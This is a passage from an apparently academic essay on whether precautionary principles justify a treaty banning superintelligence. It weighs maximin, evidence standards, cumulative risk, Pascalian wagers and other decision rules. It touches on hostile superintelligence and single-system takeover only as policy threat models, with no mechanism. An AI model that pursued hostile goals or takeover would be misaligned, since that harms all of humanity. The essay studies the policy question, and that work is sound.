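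Minimax regret favors the treaty more because, with two options and one disputed hypothesis, it always gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation in which the hypothesis has a probability of one half. That should concern people who doubt H. In the earlier example of a ban that costs 1% of L and halves the risk, the regret of not having the ban if H is true is 44% of L, and the regret of having it if H is false is 1% of L. The ban wins easily, and would do so even if there were no evidence for H, because the calculation doesn't include the quality of the evidence. If safe superintelligence would bring benefits as large as L, however, the regrets become 39% and 51% of L, and the ban loses, again regardless of the evidence for H.

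### Gardiner's four conditions

Maximin also gives bad advice in ordinary cases. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. A follower of maximin takes the first option, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if there is a 99% chance of the favourable circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 to use maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

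1. The decision-makers have no knowledge of how likely the outcomes are, or only very insecure knowledge.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. Most people would rather pay a modest premium than risk losing their house, and they care little about what else they could have bought with the money. He argues that the conditions also explain disputes over climate policy, where people who accept the principle can still disagree about whether a given case meets them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that this principle captures our intuitions about the core cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better, and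 that nobody can rank such practices as weaker or stronger forms of a single principle.

For a ban on superintelligence, the third condition is the easiest to meet, because optimists and pessimists both regard extinction as unacceptable. Many people would also grant the first, since even Carlsmith and Irving warn against taking their own figures as precise. The second is harder to meet, because a reader persuaded by Bostrom cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, which might be a thousand years of life. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. That would exclude Bostrom's argument only for people who already accept that extinction is such an outcome, even when the alternative is that everyone now alive dies within a normal lifespan. The second condition also assumes that maximin guarantees an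 acceptable minimum, but a treaty can't guarantee one if it might fail.

The fourth condition reopens the dispute over H, even though Gardiner's principle was supposed to work without an agreed probability. Pinker considers most of the AI scenarios preposterous, so for him the condition fails and maximin does not apply. Yudkowsky and Soares think the condition plainly holds. Anyone who wants to use the principle must first decide which of them is right, and can hardly do so without a rough estimate of how likely H is. Hansson similarly concluded that anyone using maximin has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that a principled cutoff is hard to find. The first and fourth conditions are also in some tension, since anyone who can tell that a threat is credible already knows something about its probability.

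### How strong the evidence must be

Philosophers and economists have tried to define more exactly when a threat is credible enough to justify precautions. The philosopher David Resnik proposes that people take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, and he would judge those arguments by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent and simplicity. He allows that people might accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible.

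By this standard, hostile superintelligence is probably plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a mechanism by which AI might acquire hostile goals, but the lack of any precedent and the gap Thorstad found in the case for H count against them. To rule H out as implausible, a critic would have to show that it is incoherent or unscientific, not just improbable. Pinker tries to do this by arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. Even if H is plausible, Resnik requires precautions to be reasonable, which includes being effective, cost-effective and proportionate to the threat. Funding safety research meets these requirements fairly easily. A ban is a large response to a threat that might be all but impossible, and people who disagree about p will disagree about whether it is proportionate.

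The economist Alan Randall makes the principle's three parts, evidence, threat and remedy, depend on one another. In his version, strong enough evidence of a serious enough threat calls for a potent enough remedy. The threat combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, while the evidence covers how complete our knowledge is. Randall adds that the more likely a remedy is to produce evidence about the threat, the less evidence people should require before adopting it, and the less serious the threat needs to be to justify it.

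Like the earlier arithmetic, Randall's rule when applied to AI favours a pause to do research over a permanent ban, if people can learn about superintelligence without building it. Randall also thinks a precautionary principle cannot settle a decision alone, because people must weigh it against other moral, economic and legal considerations.

Steel's own 2014 proposal starts with the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To build a usable version of the rule, decision-makers first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then choose the weakest evidence condition they can apply consistently, meaning that the same version must not also forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass, they choose the least costly. Steel calls these two requirements consistency and efficiency, and together they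 make up his idea of proportionality.

Suppose the target is that human beings survive the century. The weakest evidence condition would require only that nobody has ruled the danger out. Hostile AI meets that condition, but so does a nuclear war over the enforcement of a ban, so the principle would both require a ban and forbid it. Decision-makers would have to raise the standard, perhaps by asking for a detailed account of how the disaster would happen and some observations that support it. The principle could then support a ban if the case for hostile AI met the higher standard and the case for a war over enforcement did not. Many people think they know more about how wars start than about what a superintelligence would want, and they could easily reach the opposite result. Steel's principle also requires efficiency, so it would favour testing and security rules if these could meet the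 target at lower cost. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that nothing cheaper than a ban would work.

### False alarms and missed harms

Another approach concerns what people should believe, or at least assume, before they act. Statisticians distinguish a false positive, finding a connection that does not exist, from a false negative, missing one that does. Research scientists mostly guard against false positives, because errors that enter the body of knowledge can mislead others for years. But a regulator who makes a false negative may leave a poison on sale. Several philosophers therefore argue that regulators should prefer false positives to false negatives, and the European Environment Agency chapter *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists for waiting for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm.

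To set a safe dose for people, toxicologists usually divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100. They don't have to believe that people are a hundred times as sensitive as rats. The factor is a working assumption that allows for what they don't know, and they can replace it when they learn more. John Harris and Søren Holm object that giving extra weight to evidence of danger will distort people's picture of the world. The toxicologists' practice answers part of this objection, because a regulator can treat a chemical as dangerous for the time being without anyone believing that it is.

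The preference for false positives still needs a limit, and the limit comes from the costs of the two errors. If a false alarm costs F and a missed harm costs M, acting is better on average when

p > F / (F + M).

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. For the ban that costs 1% of L, F is 1% of L and M is 44% of L, so the threshold is 1/45, or 2.2%, which is also the break-even probability. The preference for false alarms is therefore a rough form of the expected-value rule, and it is right only when missed harms are the worse error. If safe superintelligence would bring benefits as large as L, a mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken launch, and the same reasoning leads to a preference for missed harms.

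In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik objects to one-sided burdens of proof on similar grounds. He prefers to weigh both sides by expected value because a strong presumption either way can lead to extreme conclusions. He thinks expected values still justify great caution about new and transformative technologies.

Peterson, in his own work, instead asks decision-makers to consider every expert view, including the unpopular ones, without combining them into a single probability that would be more precise than the evidence allows. *The precautionary principle and expert disagreement* (2021) replies that a broader conception of probability lets people combine the opinions without false precision. Under both approaches, decision-makers consider Irving's and Pinker's views. But a government that refuses to combine those views still needs a further rule for choosing what to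 do.

### Whether a greater harm lowers the standard

Price's rule about *Challenger* lowers E as the possible damage grows. Any precautionary principle seems to need this feature. In a later paper defending their argument against a critic, Carter and Peterson imagine some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down, killing ten people in one version and ten billion in the other. With a fixed standard of evidence, the authorities would need equally strong grounds for stopping the reactor in both versions, which is absurd.

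But if the standard of evidence falls as the harm grows, somebody has to judge how great the harm is, and people with different interests can judge it differently. This is the first of two puzzles that Carter and Peterson raise. The extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon is a severe loss to an environmental regulator and a minor one to a company that wants to build there. In 2012, they report, a spider believed extinct held up a $15 million highway project in Texas for several weeks.

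They consider several ways of deciding whose judgement counts. If one person's judgement that a harm is severe is enough, the standard will nearly always be low, because almost every harm is severe for someone. They expect that if all judgements count equally, developers will understate every harm and regulators will exaggerate it, so the average will barely vary with the actual damage and the standard will again be effectively fixed. The authorities could also favour different interests in different cases, but they would then need another rule for deciding which to favour in each case.

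Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, answers that this is an ordinary political problem. Any rule that weighs costs and benefits requires people to settle whose interests matter and how much, which is partly what politics is for. Once they have settled how bad losing the salmon would be, the standard of evidence follows, and they don't have to negotiate it separately. Carter and Peterson reply that he has confused applying a rule with formulating it. A rule that any surplus should go to the neediest is clear, even if people disagree about who the neediest are. But they argue that a precautionary principle is incomplete as a rule if its evidence condition depends on an unspecified judgement of harm.

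Steglich-Petersen seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. A principle can leave the scale of harm to a legislature and still state how the required evidence falls along that scale, just as a tax law can refer to a price index that someone else compiles. The prediction that average judgements will barely respond to actual damage is also doubtful when the damage is extreme. Even a developer indifferent to ten deaths would care about ten billion, since he would almost certainly be among the dead. For the same reason, the puzzle hardly affects arguments about extinction, where both sides already agree about how bad the harm would be.

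### Doubt about the estimate itself

Most defenders of precaution accept a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people ignore a risk. Without one, they would have to guard against every risk, including a one in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives. Carter and Peterson's second puzzle is about how to apply the threshold when the probability is in doubt. Suppose a scientist estimates that a substance has a one in a billion chance of causing cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct. Ignoring the risk would be unreasonable, since the true probability could be much higher.

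The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them, which gives a one in 100 billion chance that the substance is dangerous. This is backwards, because the less anyone trusts the estimate, the smaller the danger appears. Multiplying the chance that the substance is safe by the 1% instead gives a probability of safety of just under 1%, so less trust in the estimate strengthens the case for precaution. Carter and Peterson prefer that answer but see no principled reason to calculate it that way.

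Setting separate thresholds for a risk's probability and for confidence in that probability doesn't work either. A rule might let people ignore a risk if it is below one in a million and they are at least 90% sure of the figure. They could then ignore a risk of one in two million if they were 91% sure of it, but would have to take precautions against a risk of one in a trillion if they were 89% sure.

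According to Steglich-Petersen, the principled reason for calculating the probability of safety is that the Wingspread statement and others like it put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, who has to show that it is safe. He adds that this fits a familiar view on which the evidence needed for knowledge depends on what is at stake. A sign on a bank's door may be enough for someone to know that it opens on Saturday when little depends on it, but not when a friend's life does. Similarly, the more damage an activity might do, the more certain people must be that it is safe before they allow it.

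He argues that without that presumption, doubt about a forecast is not in itself a reason to expect more danger. Suppose someone in Baltimore reads that there is an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then realises there is a 50% chance the forecast was for Chicago. That doubt alone gives no reason to think storms in Baltimore more or less likely than 80%. It raises the estimated risk only for someone who already leans towards expecting danger.

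Carter and Peterson are unconvinced for two reasons. First, the fact that many defenders of precaution put the burden of proof on the proposer does not show that they are right to. Second, a rule about who must supply the information does not specify how to combine it. A company that has to prove its product safe could calculate either the probability of safety or the probability of danger, and when the estimates are doubtful, the two calculations lead to different conclusions.

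Their second point is correct, but the puzzle has a solution in the formula that Ord and colleagues used for the Large Hadron Collider. Both calculations leave out a number, the probability of harm if the estimate is wrong. Call it x. The overall probability that the substance causes cancer is

0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × x.

Multiplying the two original numbers amounts to assuming that x is zero, meaning that a mistaken estimate implies no danger. Carter and Peterson's calculation of the probability of safety amounts to assuming that x is 1, meaning that a mistaken estimate implies certain cancer. Neither assumption is reasonable for most substances. If about one in a thousand substances of this kind causes cancer, x is 0.001 and the overall risk is about one in a thousand. In the weather example, x is the chance of storms in Baltimore if the forecast was for Chicago. If x is also 80%, doubt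 about which city the forecast was for doesn't change the overall chance of storms. If x is 20%, the overall chance falls to 50%.

The same formula shows how far doubt can support an argument about AI. Suppose someone puts H at one in a million, but admits a 5% chance that his reasoning is mistaken and would put H at 10% if it were. His overall figure should be about 0.5%, which is far too high to ignore but below the 2.2% at which the ban in the earlier example breaks even. He should therefore take the threat seriously and perhaps support some research, but he isn't obliged to support a ban. Advocates can't change that by pointing out that nobody is certain. They have to raise his estimate of the chance that he is mistaken, or of x, the probability of H if he is.

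### Many small steps

Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next hundred advanced AI systems will be fatal to humanity, and that the fatal one is equally likely to be any of the hundred. A regulator applies a precautionary principle only to risks above 1%. The first system has a 0.5% chance of being fatal, so the regulator approves it. The risk rises slowly with each harmless system, but even the hundredth has only a 0.99% chance of being fatal if the first ninety-nine were harmless. The regulator judges each system separately and never breaks the rule, yet approves a series with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

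In *Time for caution*, Thoma (2022) argues that precautionary principles have this difficulty in general, because the risks that are grave and likely enough to trigger them typically build up over time. Hansson had warned in 1997 that caution depends on how people divide up their decisions: "Local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness." Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle works only if it constrains a whole course of action, and she doubts that people will keep to such a principle. Thresholds are vague, so no single step seems to cross them. People also tend to disregard risks they have already run.

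The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies this to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each decision to build or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the danger and promises real benefits in medicine, public services or economic growth. A government that considers these decisions one at a time will therefore find that the principle permits each system, and probably even favours it. If the government considers them all together, the principle would likely recommend caution. The principle doesn't settle which approach is right. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider the decisions one at a time, given how they have dealt with climate change. She thinks an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban, and is uncomfortable relying on one. A regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope that an accident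 would lead to a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end.

Vredenburgh also adopts the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is one of sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a single system. An accumulative risk grows as people build AI into more of the institutions they depend on, until an otherwise manageable shock brings those institutions down together. She compares this to banks before a financial crisis. As regulation loosened, the banks held less and less cash, but for years a bank in trouble could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests to look for this kind of weakness, and she would like researchers to develop similar tests for society's dependence on AI.

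The obvious remedy is to judge the series as a whole, which works better for accumulative risks. Systems already in use keep adding to the fragility, so a regulator has good reason to count them and set a limit on the total. The exact limit will be arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but that doesn't justify always allowing one more system.

For decisive risks, it is less clear what a regulator should count. If the first sixty systems prove harmless, the danger they posed is over and is no longer a reason to refuse the sixty-first. A regulator with a fixed risk allowance could therefore keep resetting its count to zero and approve all hundred. It is better to estimate the risk from the rest of the series, which is 50% at the start and still about 29% after sixty harmless systems, far above the regulator's limit.

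Looking ahead only helps if today's government can bind later ones, each of which will face a decision about its next system. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency* models a decision-maker who may pass a tipping point without knowing it. In the model, committing to a precautionary limit at the start is the best policy when the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because a decision-maker who chooses step by step would then speed up too quickly. That condition fits a technology whose early versions are mostly harmless. An AI treaty could serve as such a commitment, but it would have to cover every developer, since a company whose systems each add a 0.5% risk can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from its competitors.

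People who use expected values don't need a special rule for a series of decisions. They count a 0.5% chance of losing L as a loss of 0.5% of L each time, so small losses add up correctly. Thresholds cause the difficulty, and defenders of precaution cannot easily give them up. As *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out, most defenders want to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, so they must either overlook small differences in risk or set a level below which the principle does not apply.

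Judging the series as a whole also makes no difference to someone who rejects H. The regulator's hundred systems carry a combined risk of 50% only because the example assumed it. A regulator who shared the doubter's estimate of 0.001 for p would estimate the combined risk of all hundred at no more than 0.1%, so the whole series would fall below the 1% limit, as the first system did.

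## The objection that the argument would justify too much

If the evidence condition of a precautionary principle is weak enough, people can use the principle to demand protection against almost anything. Critics compare such principles to the wager that the mathematician Blaise Pascal put to his readers in the seventeenth century. Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so people should decide by what they stood to gain. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out the wager as a table, with p here for the probability that God exists:

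| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for God | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| Wager against God | Finite | Finite | Finite |

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinity, so wagering for God has the higher expected value as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. Some writers have reasoned about catastrophes in the same way. Anthony Kenny argued in 1985 that worldwide nuclear war would be infinitely bad, and Derek Leben argued in 2020 that because AI might lead to an infinite loss, the risks of pursuing it outweigh the benefits.

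But an infinite stake makes the argument useless. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has the same expected value as wagering outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true of a lottery in which only one ticket in a million leads to the wager. A government that put an infinite value on avoiding extinction would likewise have no reason to sign a treaty rather than toss a coin to decide whether to sign it.

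A very large finite stake avoids this problem. As Hájek and Jackson point out, Pascal's audience is finite, so among the members who give God's existence a probability above zero, someone gives it the lowest. A reward large enough to persuade that person will persuade all the others in that group. An advocate of a ban on superintelligence could use the same approach by counting every future generation, which might make L so large that the ban seems worthwhile even to someone who puts H at one in a billion.

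### Manson's catastrophe principle

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson described a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution. As Turner and Hartzell explain, it faces the same objection as Pascal's wager. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to protect themselves. Similarly, someone can always describe a catastrophe that the precaution itself might cause. In Manson's example, which Rendall (2017) retells in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist regimes to power and end in nuclear war. Because the principle applies to any possible catastrophe, it would forbid the cuts as well as require them.

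Raising the stakes doesn't help. As L grows, the K/L in the break-even rule shrinks towards zero, and what remains is

p × q × e > r.

When an advocate counts trillions of future people, the financial cost of the precaution no longer matters. Any added chance of a different catastrophe still matters as much as before, so the advocate has to show that the precaution prevents more danger than it creates.

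Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller offers a wager to people who are not convinced by these models or by the claim that they have a moral duty to prevent catastrophe at any cost. Haller argues that prudence should persuade them instead, drawing on Pascal and on William James, who defended committing oneself to some beliefs before the evidence is in.

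Whether this argument withstands Manson's objection depends on how much weight people give the models. If they give them none, a disaster caused by stopping the activity is as credible to them as one caused by continuing, so they have no prudential reason to prefer either. If they think the models are probably wrong but might be right, and they know of no comparable reason to fear the precaution, then a precaution with small enough drawbacks is a good bet, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. So Haller's wager could persuade someone who gives H a 5% probability, but probably not Pinker.

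### Sunstein and the risks of doing nothing

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) extends the complaint to everyday regulation. He considers a strong principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. For example, a new drug may cause side effects if an agency approves it, but patients may die of the disease while the agency waits for proof of safety.

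Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to assume nature is safe and technology dangerous. They worry more about plane crashes, which come easily to mind, than about heat waves. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. We can't work out from these biases whether superintelligence or a ban on it is the greater danger. Some could exaggerate the case for a ban, since the medicines it might prevent are gains that nobody has yet had. Others could weaken the case, because human extinction has never happened and so doesn't come easily to mind.

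One reply is that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal. Ahteensuu (2007) argues that the charge of incoherence defeats only implausible versions of the principle. Rendall accepts that almost anything people do could in theory end in disaster, but points out that scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous. Nobody has comparable evidence that emissions cuts lead to nuclear war. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, adds that safety engineers at nuclear plants can't adopt the philosophers' habit of inventing gods with strange motives.

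This reply keeps the principle from being paralyzing, and it is close to Sunstein's own position. He agrees that it makes sense to spend heavily to guard against unlikely disasters such as terrorist attacks. But the reply requires comparing how likely the two dangers are, and strong precautionary principles were attractive partly because they seemed to make that comparison unnecessary.

### Peterson's proof

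*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, meaning outcomes worse than some cut-off. Each of the paper's two proofs shows that the principle conflicts with other sensible rules for choosing.

One proof concerns the principle that people should prefer the option less likely to be fatal, and should regard two options as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose a thousand deaths and a million deaths both count as fatal.

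1. Option A has a 2% chance of a thousand deaths and a 1% chance of a million. Option B has a 1% chance of a thousand deaths and a 2% chance of a million. Otherwise nobody dies.
2. Both options have a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so according to the principle they are equally good.
3. Other things being equal, an option is better if it makes the worse outcome less likely, so A is better than B.
4. A cannot be both better than B and equally good.

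A defender can avoid this objection by dropping the assumption of equal likelihood, as Stewart (2025) notes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Counting only extinction as fatal also avoids it.

The other proof uses a much weaker principle, which Peterson thinks no advocate of precaution could reject. People should prefer the option less likely to be fatal, but only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson adds a trade-off condition, that a change in the chances of nonfatal outcomes can be exactly balanced by a change in the chance of a fatal one. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates the trade-off with figures like these:

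| Value of the outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Option B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

If only the −10 outcome is fatal, the contradiction follows in three steps:

1. A has the better chance of the best outcome and B has the lower chance of the fatal one. Both have an average value of zero, so by the trade-off condition they are equally good.
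2. A is fatal 25% of the time and B 15%. If that difference is large enough, the principle ranks B above A.
3. B cannot be both better than A and equally good.

Peterson's full version also assumes that people can rank all their options consistently, and that an option is never worse than another if its results are at least as good in every circumstance. Stewart proves that the conflict arises without these assumptions, even if people cannot compare the value or likelihood of every outcome. It requires only one pair of options in which the one considerably more likely to be fatal is still an acceptable choice.

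Boyer-Kassem has three objections. First, Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, but precaution often matters most when they can't. Nobody had listed a hole in the ozone layer among the possible effects of the chemicals that caused it. Stewart answers that the principle can hardly guide a choice unless people specify the outcomes at least roughly. Extinction by AI is specific enough for Peterson's proof to apply.

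Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the trade-off condition. Advocates of precaution believe that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit could make up for a greater chance of them. This means they already reject the trade-off condition, so the proof shows only that they disagree with Peterson.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that the weaker principle compares only the most likely way in which each option could be fatal. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can use one of two methods. The first would kill the team in one circumstance, which has a probability of 10%. The second would kill them in any of six circumstances, each with a probability of 5%. Peterson's principle favours the second method because 5% is less than 10%, even though that method has a 30% chance of killing the team overall. Stewart's version avoids this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the circumstances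 in which an option leads to the same catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem defended his objections against Peterson's reply in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), though according to Stewart he seems to concede there that Peterson's handling of uncertainty can be defended. The objection about trade-offs seems the strongest, but a person who relies on that objection must refuse any sizeable increase in the chance of extinction, even in return for a cure for every disease. Many people would accept this, but they would still need to know whether the ban or the technology was more likely to end in extinction. Someone who rejects H and fears a war over enforcement could use the same principle to reject the ban. According to *The precautionary principle and expert disagreement*, Peterson would keep the principle only as a guide to what people should believe.

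Stewart suggests a compromise that allows for uncertain probabilities. Decision-makers first keep only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate. From these, they choose the one with the highest expected value on its most pessimistic reasonable estimate. Take the earlier ban, which costs 1% of L and halves the danger, and suppose any value of p between 0.001 and 0.5 is reasonable. The ban is best at 0.5 and doing nothing is best at 0.001, so both options pass the first test. At 0.5, the worst case for both, doing nothing has an expected loss of 45% of L and the ban one of 23.5%, so Stewart's rule selects the ban. The result is the same for any range whose highest value is above the break-even probability of 2.2%, but someone like Pinker may deny that any value that high is reasonable.

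### Very small probabilities

Even people who compare the two dangers can reach strange conclusions if the stakes are large enough. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2007 with a story he called Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 version, which Hájek and Jackson retell, a mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so he hands it over. By the same reasoning, he should offer his wallet to any stranger who might conceivably have such powers.

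One response is that another mugger might reward Pascal just as richly for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another is to apply a de minimis threshold. This lets Pascal keep his wallet, but such thresholds have problems besides ignoring small risks that can add up. Suppose a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people, and will release it in return for someone's wallet if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but giving up the wallet seems reasonable. A threshold high enough to exclude the mugger's offer may also exclude the warlord's.

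Some philosophers try to ignore only far-fetched possibilities, but nobody has found a definition of "far-fetched" that avoids new paradoxes. Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can also be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

The alternative is what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any modest benefit that is guaranteed. A fanatic would prefer some tiny chance of saving a vast number of people to saving 1,000 people for certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that fanaticism is hard to avoid. If people can repeatedly exchange a chance of saving lives for a slightly smaller chance of saving far more, each exchange looks like an improvement, but enough exchanges leave them with only a minute chance of an enormous benefit. To reject that result, they must either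 refuse one of the exchanges, which looks absurdly cautious, or hold that a series of improvements can leave them worse off. Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse.

Philosophers have not settled this, but most decisions about disputed catastrophes don't depend on the answer. A doubter who gives H a probability of one in a thousand is still far above most proposed thresholds, and has to weigh the danger in the ordinary way. Only people who put the probability of H at around one in a million or less can use a threshold to set the danger aside.

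### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 studies in 2009 and warned of a small but significant chance that the planet would warm by 10 or even 20 degrees. Under what he called the dismal theorem, the expected loss has no upper limit if damage grows fast enough relative to how fast its probability falls.

For example, suppose there is a one in two chance of losing 1 unit, a one in four chance of losing 2 units, a one in eight chance of losing 4 units, and so on without end. Each possibility adds half a unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, even though very large losses are very unlikely. With winnings instead of losses, this is an old puzzle called the St Petersburg game. Its expected winnings are infinite, but according to Hájek and Jackson, most people would pay no more than $20 to play.

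William Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had exaggerated the probability of catastrophe. According to Rendall, Nordhaus thought a catastrophe would require three improbable things together: an unusually sensitive climate, unusually severe damage, and unusual complacency among scientists and governments about the warning signs. He also thought that anyone who accepted Weitzman's theorem would worry about an endless number of infinitely bad outcomes, and might even start wars to prevent distant threats.

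The part about complacency is less reassuring for AI. Warming takes decades, and governments can respond to the first signs of it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a superintelligence would leave people no time to correct a mistake. Anyone who uses Nordhaus's argument against them would first have to show that clear warnings would come early enough to act on.

Weitzman answered Nordhaus with the example of a homeowner whose two advisers seem equally credible but disagree about whether the owner needs fire insurance. Weitzman thought it would be foolish to decide by tossing a coin, because going without insurance is the more costly mistake. In Rendall's numerical version, the policy costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire. The owner gives a 60% chance that the risk is one in 10,000, as one adviser believes, and a 40% chance that it is one in 1,000, as the other believes.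 The weighted average risk is 0.046%, which makes the policy worth about $230, so the owner should buy it even though the reassuring adviser is more likely to be right.

Rendall thinks Weitzman meant that the loss would be enormous, not infinite. In that case, probabilities still matter, and governments can compare the danger of emissions with the danger of cutting them. They can also treat fire insurance as a model for climate policy, though the climate risk is harder to estimate because insurers have records of thousands of house fires and no one has records of planets that warmed by 20 degrees.

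### Munthe's question about when to stop

Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that the usual reasons for taking existential risks seriously set no limit on how much a government should spend on them. If the harm would be total, more research always seems worth the money, so a single risk could use up all of a society's resources.

Munthe asked why people who worry about existential risks don't also go to church as a precaution against hell. Olle Häggström replied that rival religions cancel one another out, that religious doctrines have much weaker evidence than the risks he worries about, and that he wants only a moderate effort. Munthe answers that there are as many imaginable catastrophes as gods, and that a cutoff for weak evidence would be arbitrary. He adds that people who say the stakes are overwhelming should explain why a moderate effort is enough. Häggström's point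 about evidence is better than Munthe allows, because people can weight a poorly supported danger by its probability instead of applying a cutoff. But if they also treat the stakes as almost unlimited, Munthe is right that they will find it hard to justify stopping at a moderate effort.

Munthe offers two ways to set a limit. One is to find an option that is good enough. Suppose a government can use a new technology at once, ban it forever, or choose among eight amounts of research in between. If one of those amounts is good enough, doing less is irresponsible and doing more costs too much. The standard has to be absolute, because if it depended on the stakes in each case, only total commitment would be good enough against extinction. He admits that nobody has yet worked out such a standard.

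His other answer, which he slightly prefers, is practical. People are reluctant to start a project with no end in sight, and reluctant to stop once they have started. Governments should therefore set end points and conditions for stopping in advance, even if these are somewhat arbitrary. This works better for research budgets than for bans. If a research programme ends too soon, the danger is no greater than before, but if a ban on superintelligence expires before anyone knows whether H is true, the danger returns. Yudkowsky and Soares would have good reason to reject an arbitrary end date, but they could accept a condition, such as a test that an AI system must pass, if people could agree on the test.

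### Two versions of the objection for AI

In 2005, the philosopher Steve Clarke applied Manson's and Sunstein's objections to AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that precautionary principles strong enough to justify serious restrictions on such research lead to contradictory policies, while weaker principles don't seem to justify the restrictions. For example, if a mere possibility of disaster is reason enough to halt AI research, it is also reason enough to forbid the halt, since AI might one day help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

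Clarke's dilemma is convincing if the only choice is between a principle that requires no evidence and one that requires nearly complete evidence. Steel tries to find a standard in between with his consistency requirement. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard is too high, the principle will no longer apply to the uncertain threats it was meant for. Whether hostile AI meets an intermediate standard depends on the evidence for H, and there was much less of it in 2005.

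Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work can itself make the catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument for AI has four premises:

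1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle and consider several replies. One is that safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment and requires ever greater precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be disastrous. Another reply is that people could limit the damage, but they think undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. They also discuss a terrorist who plans to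 destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but people should obviously still save it.

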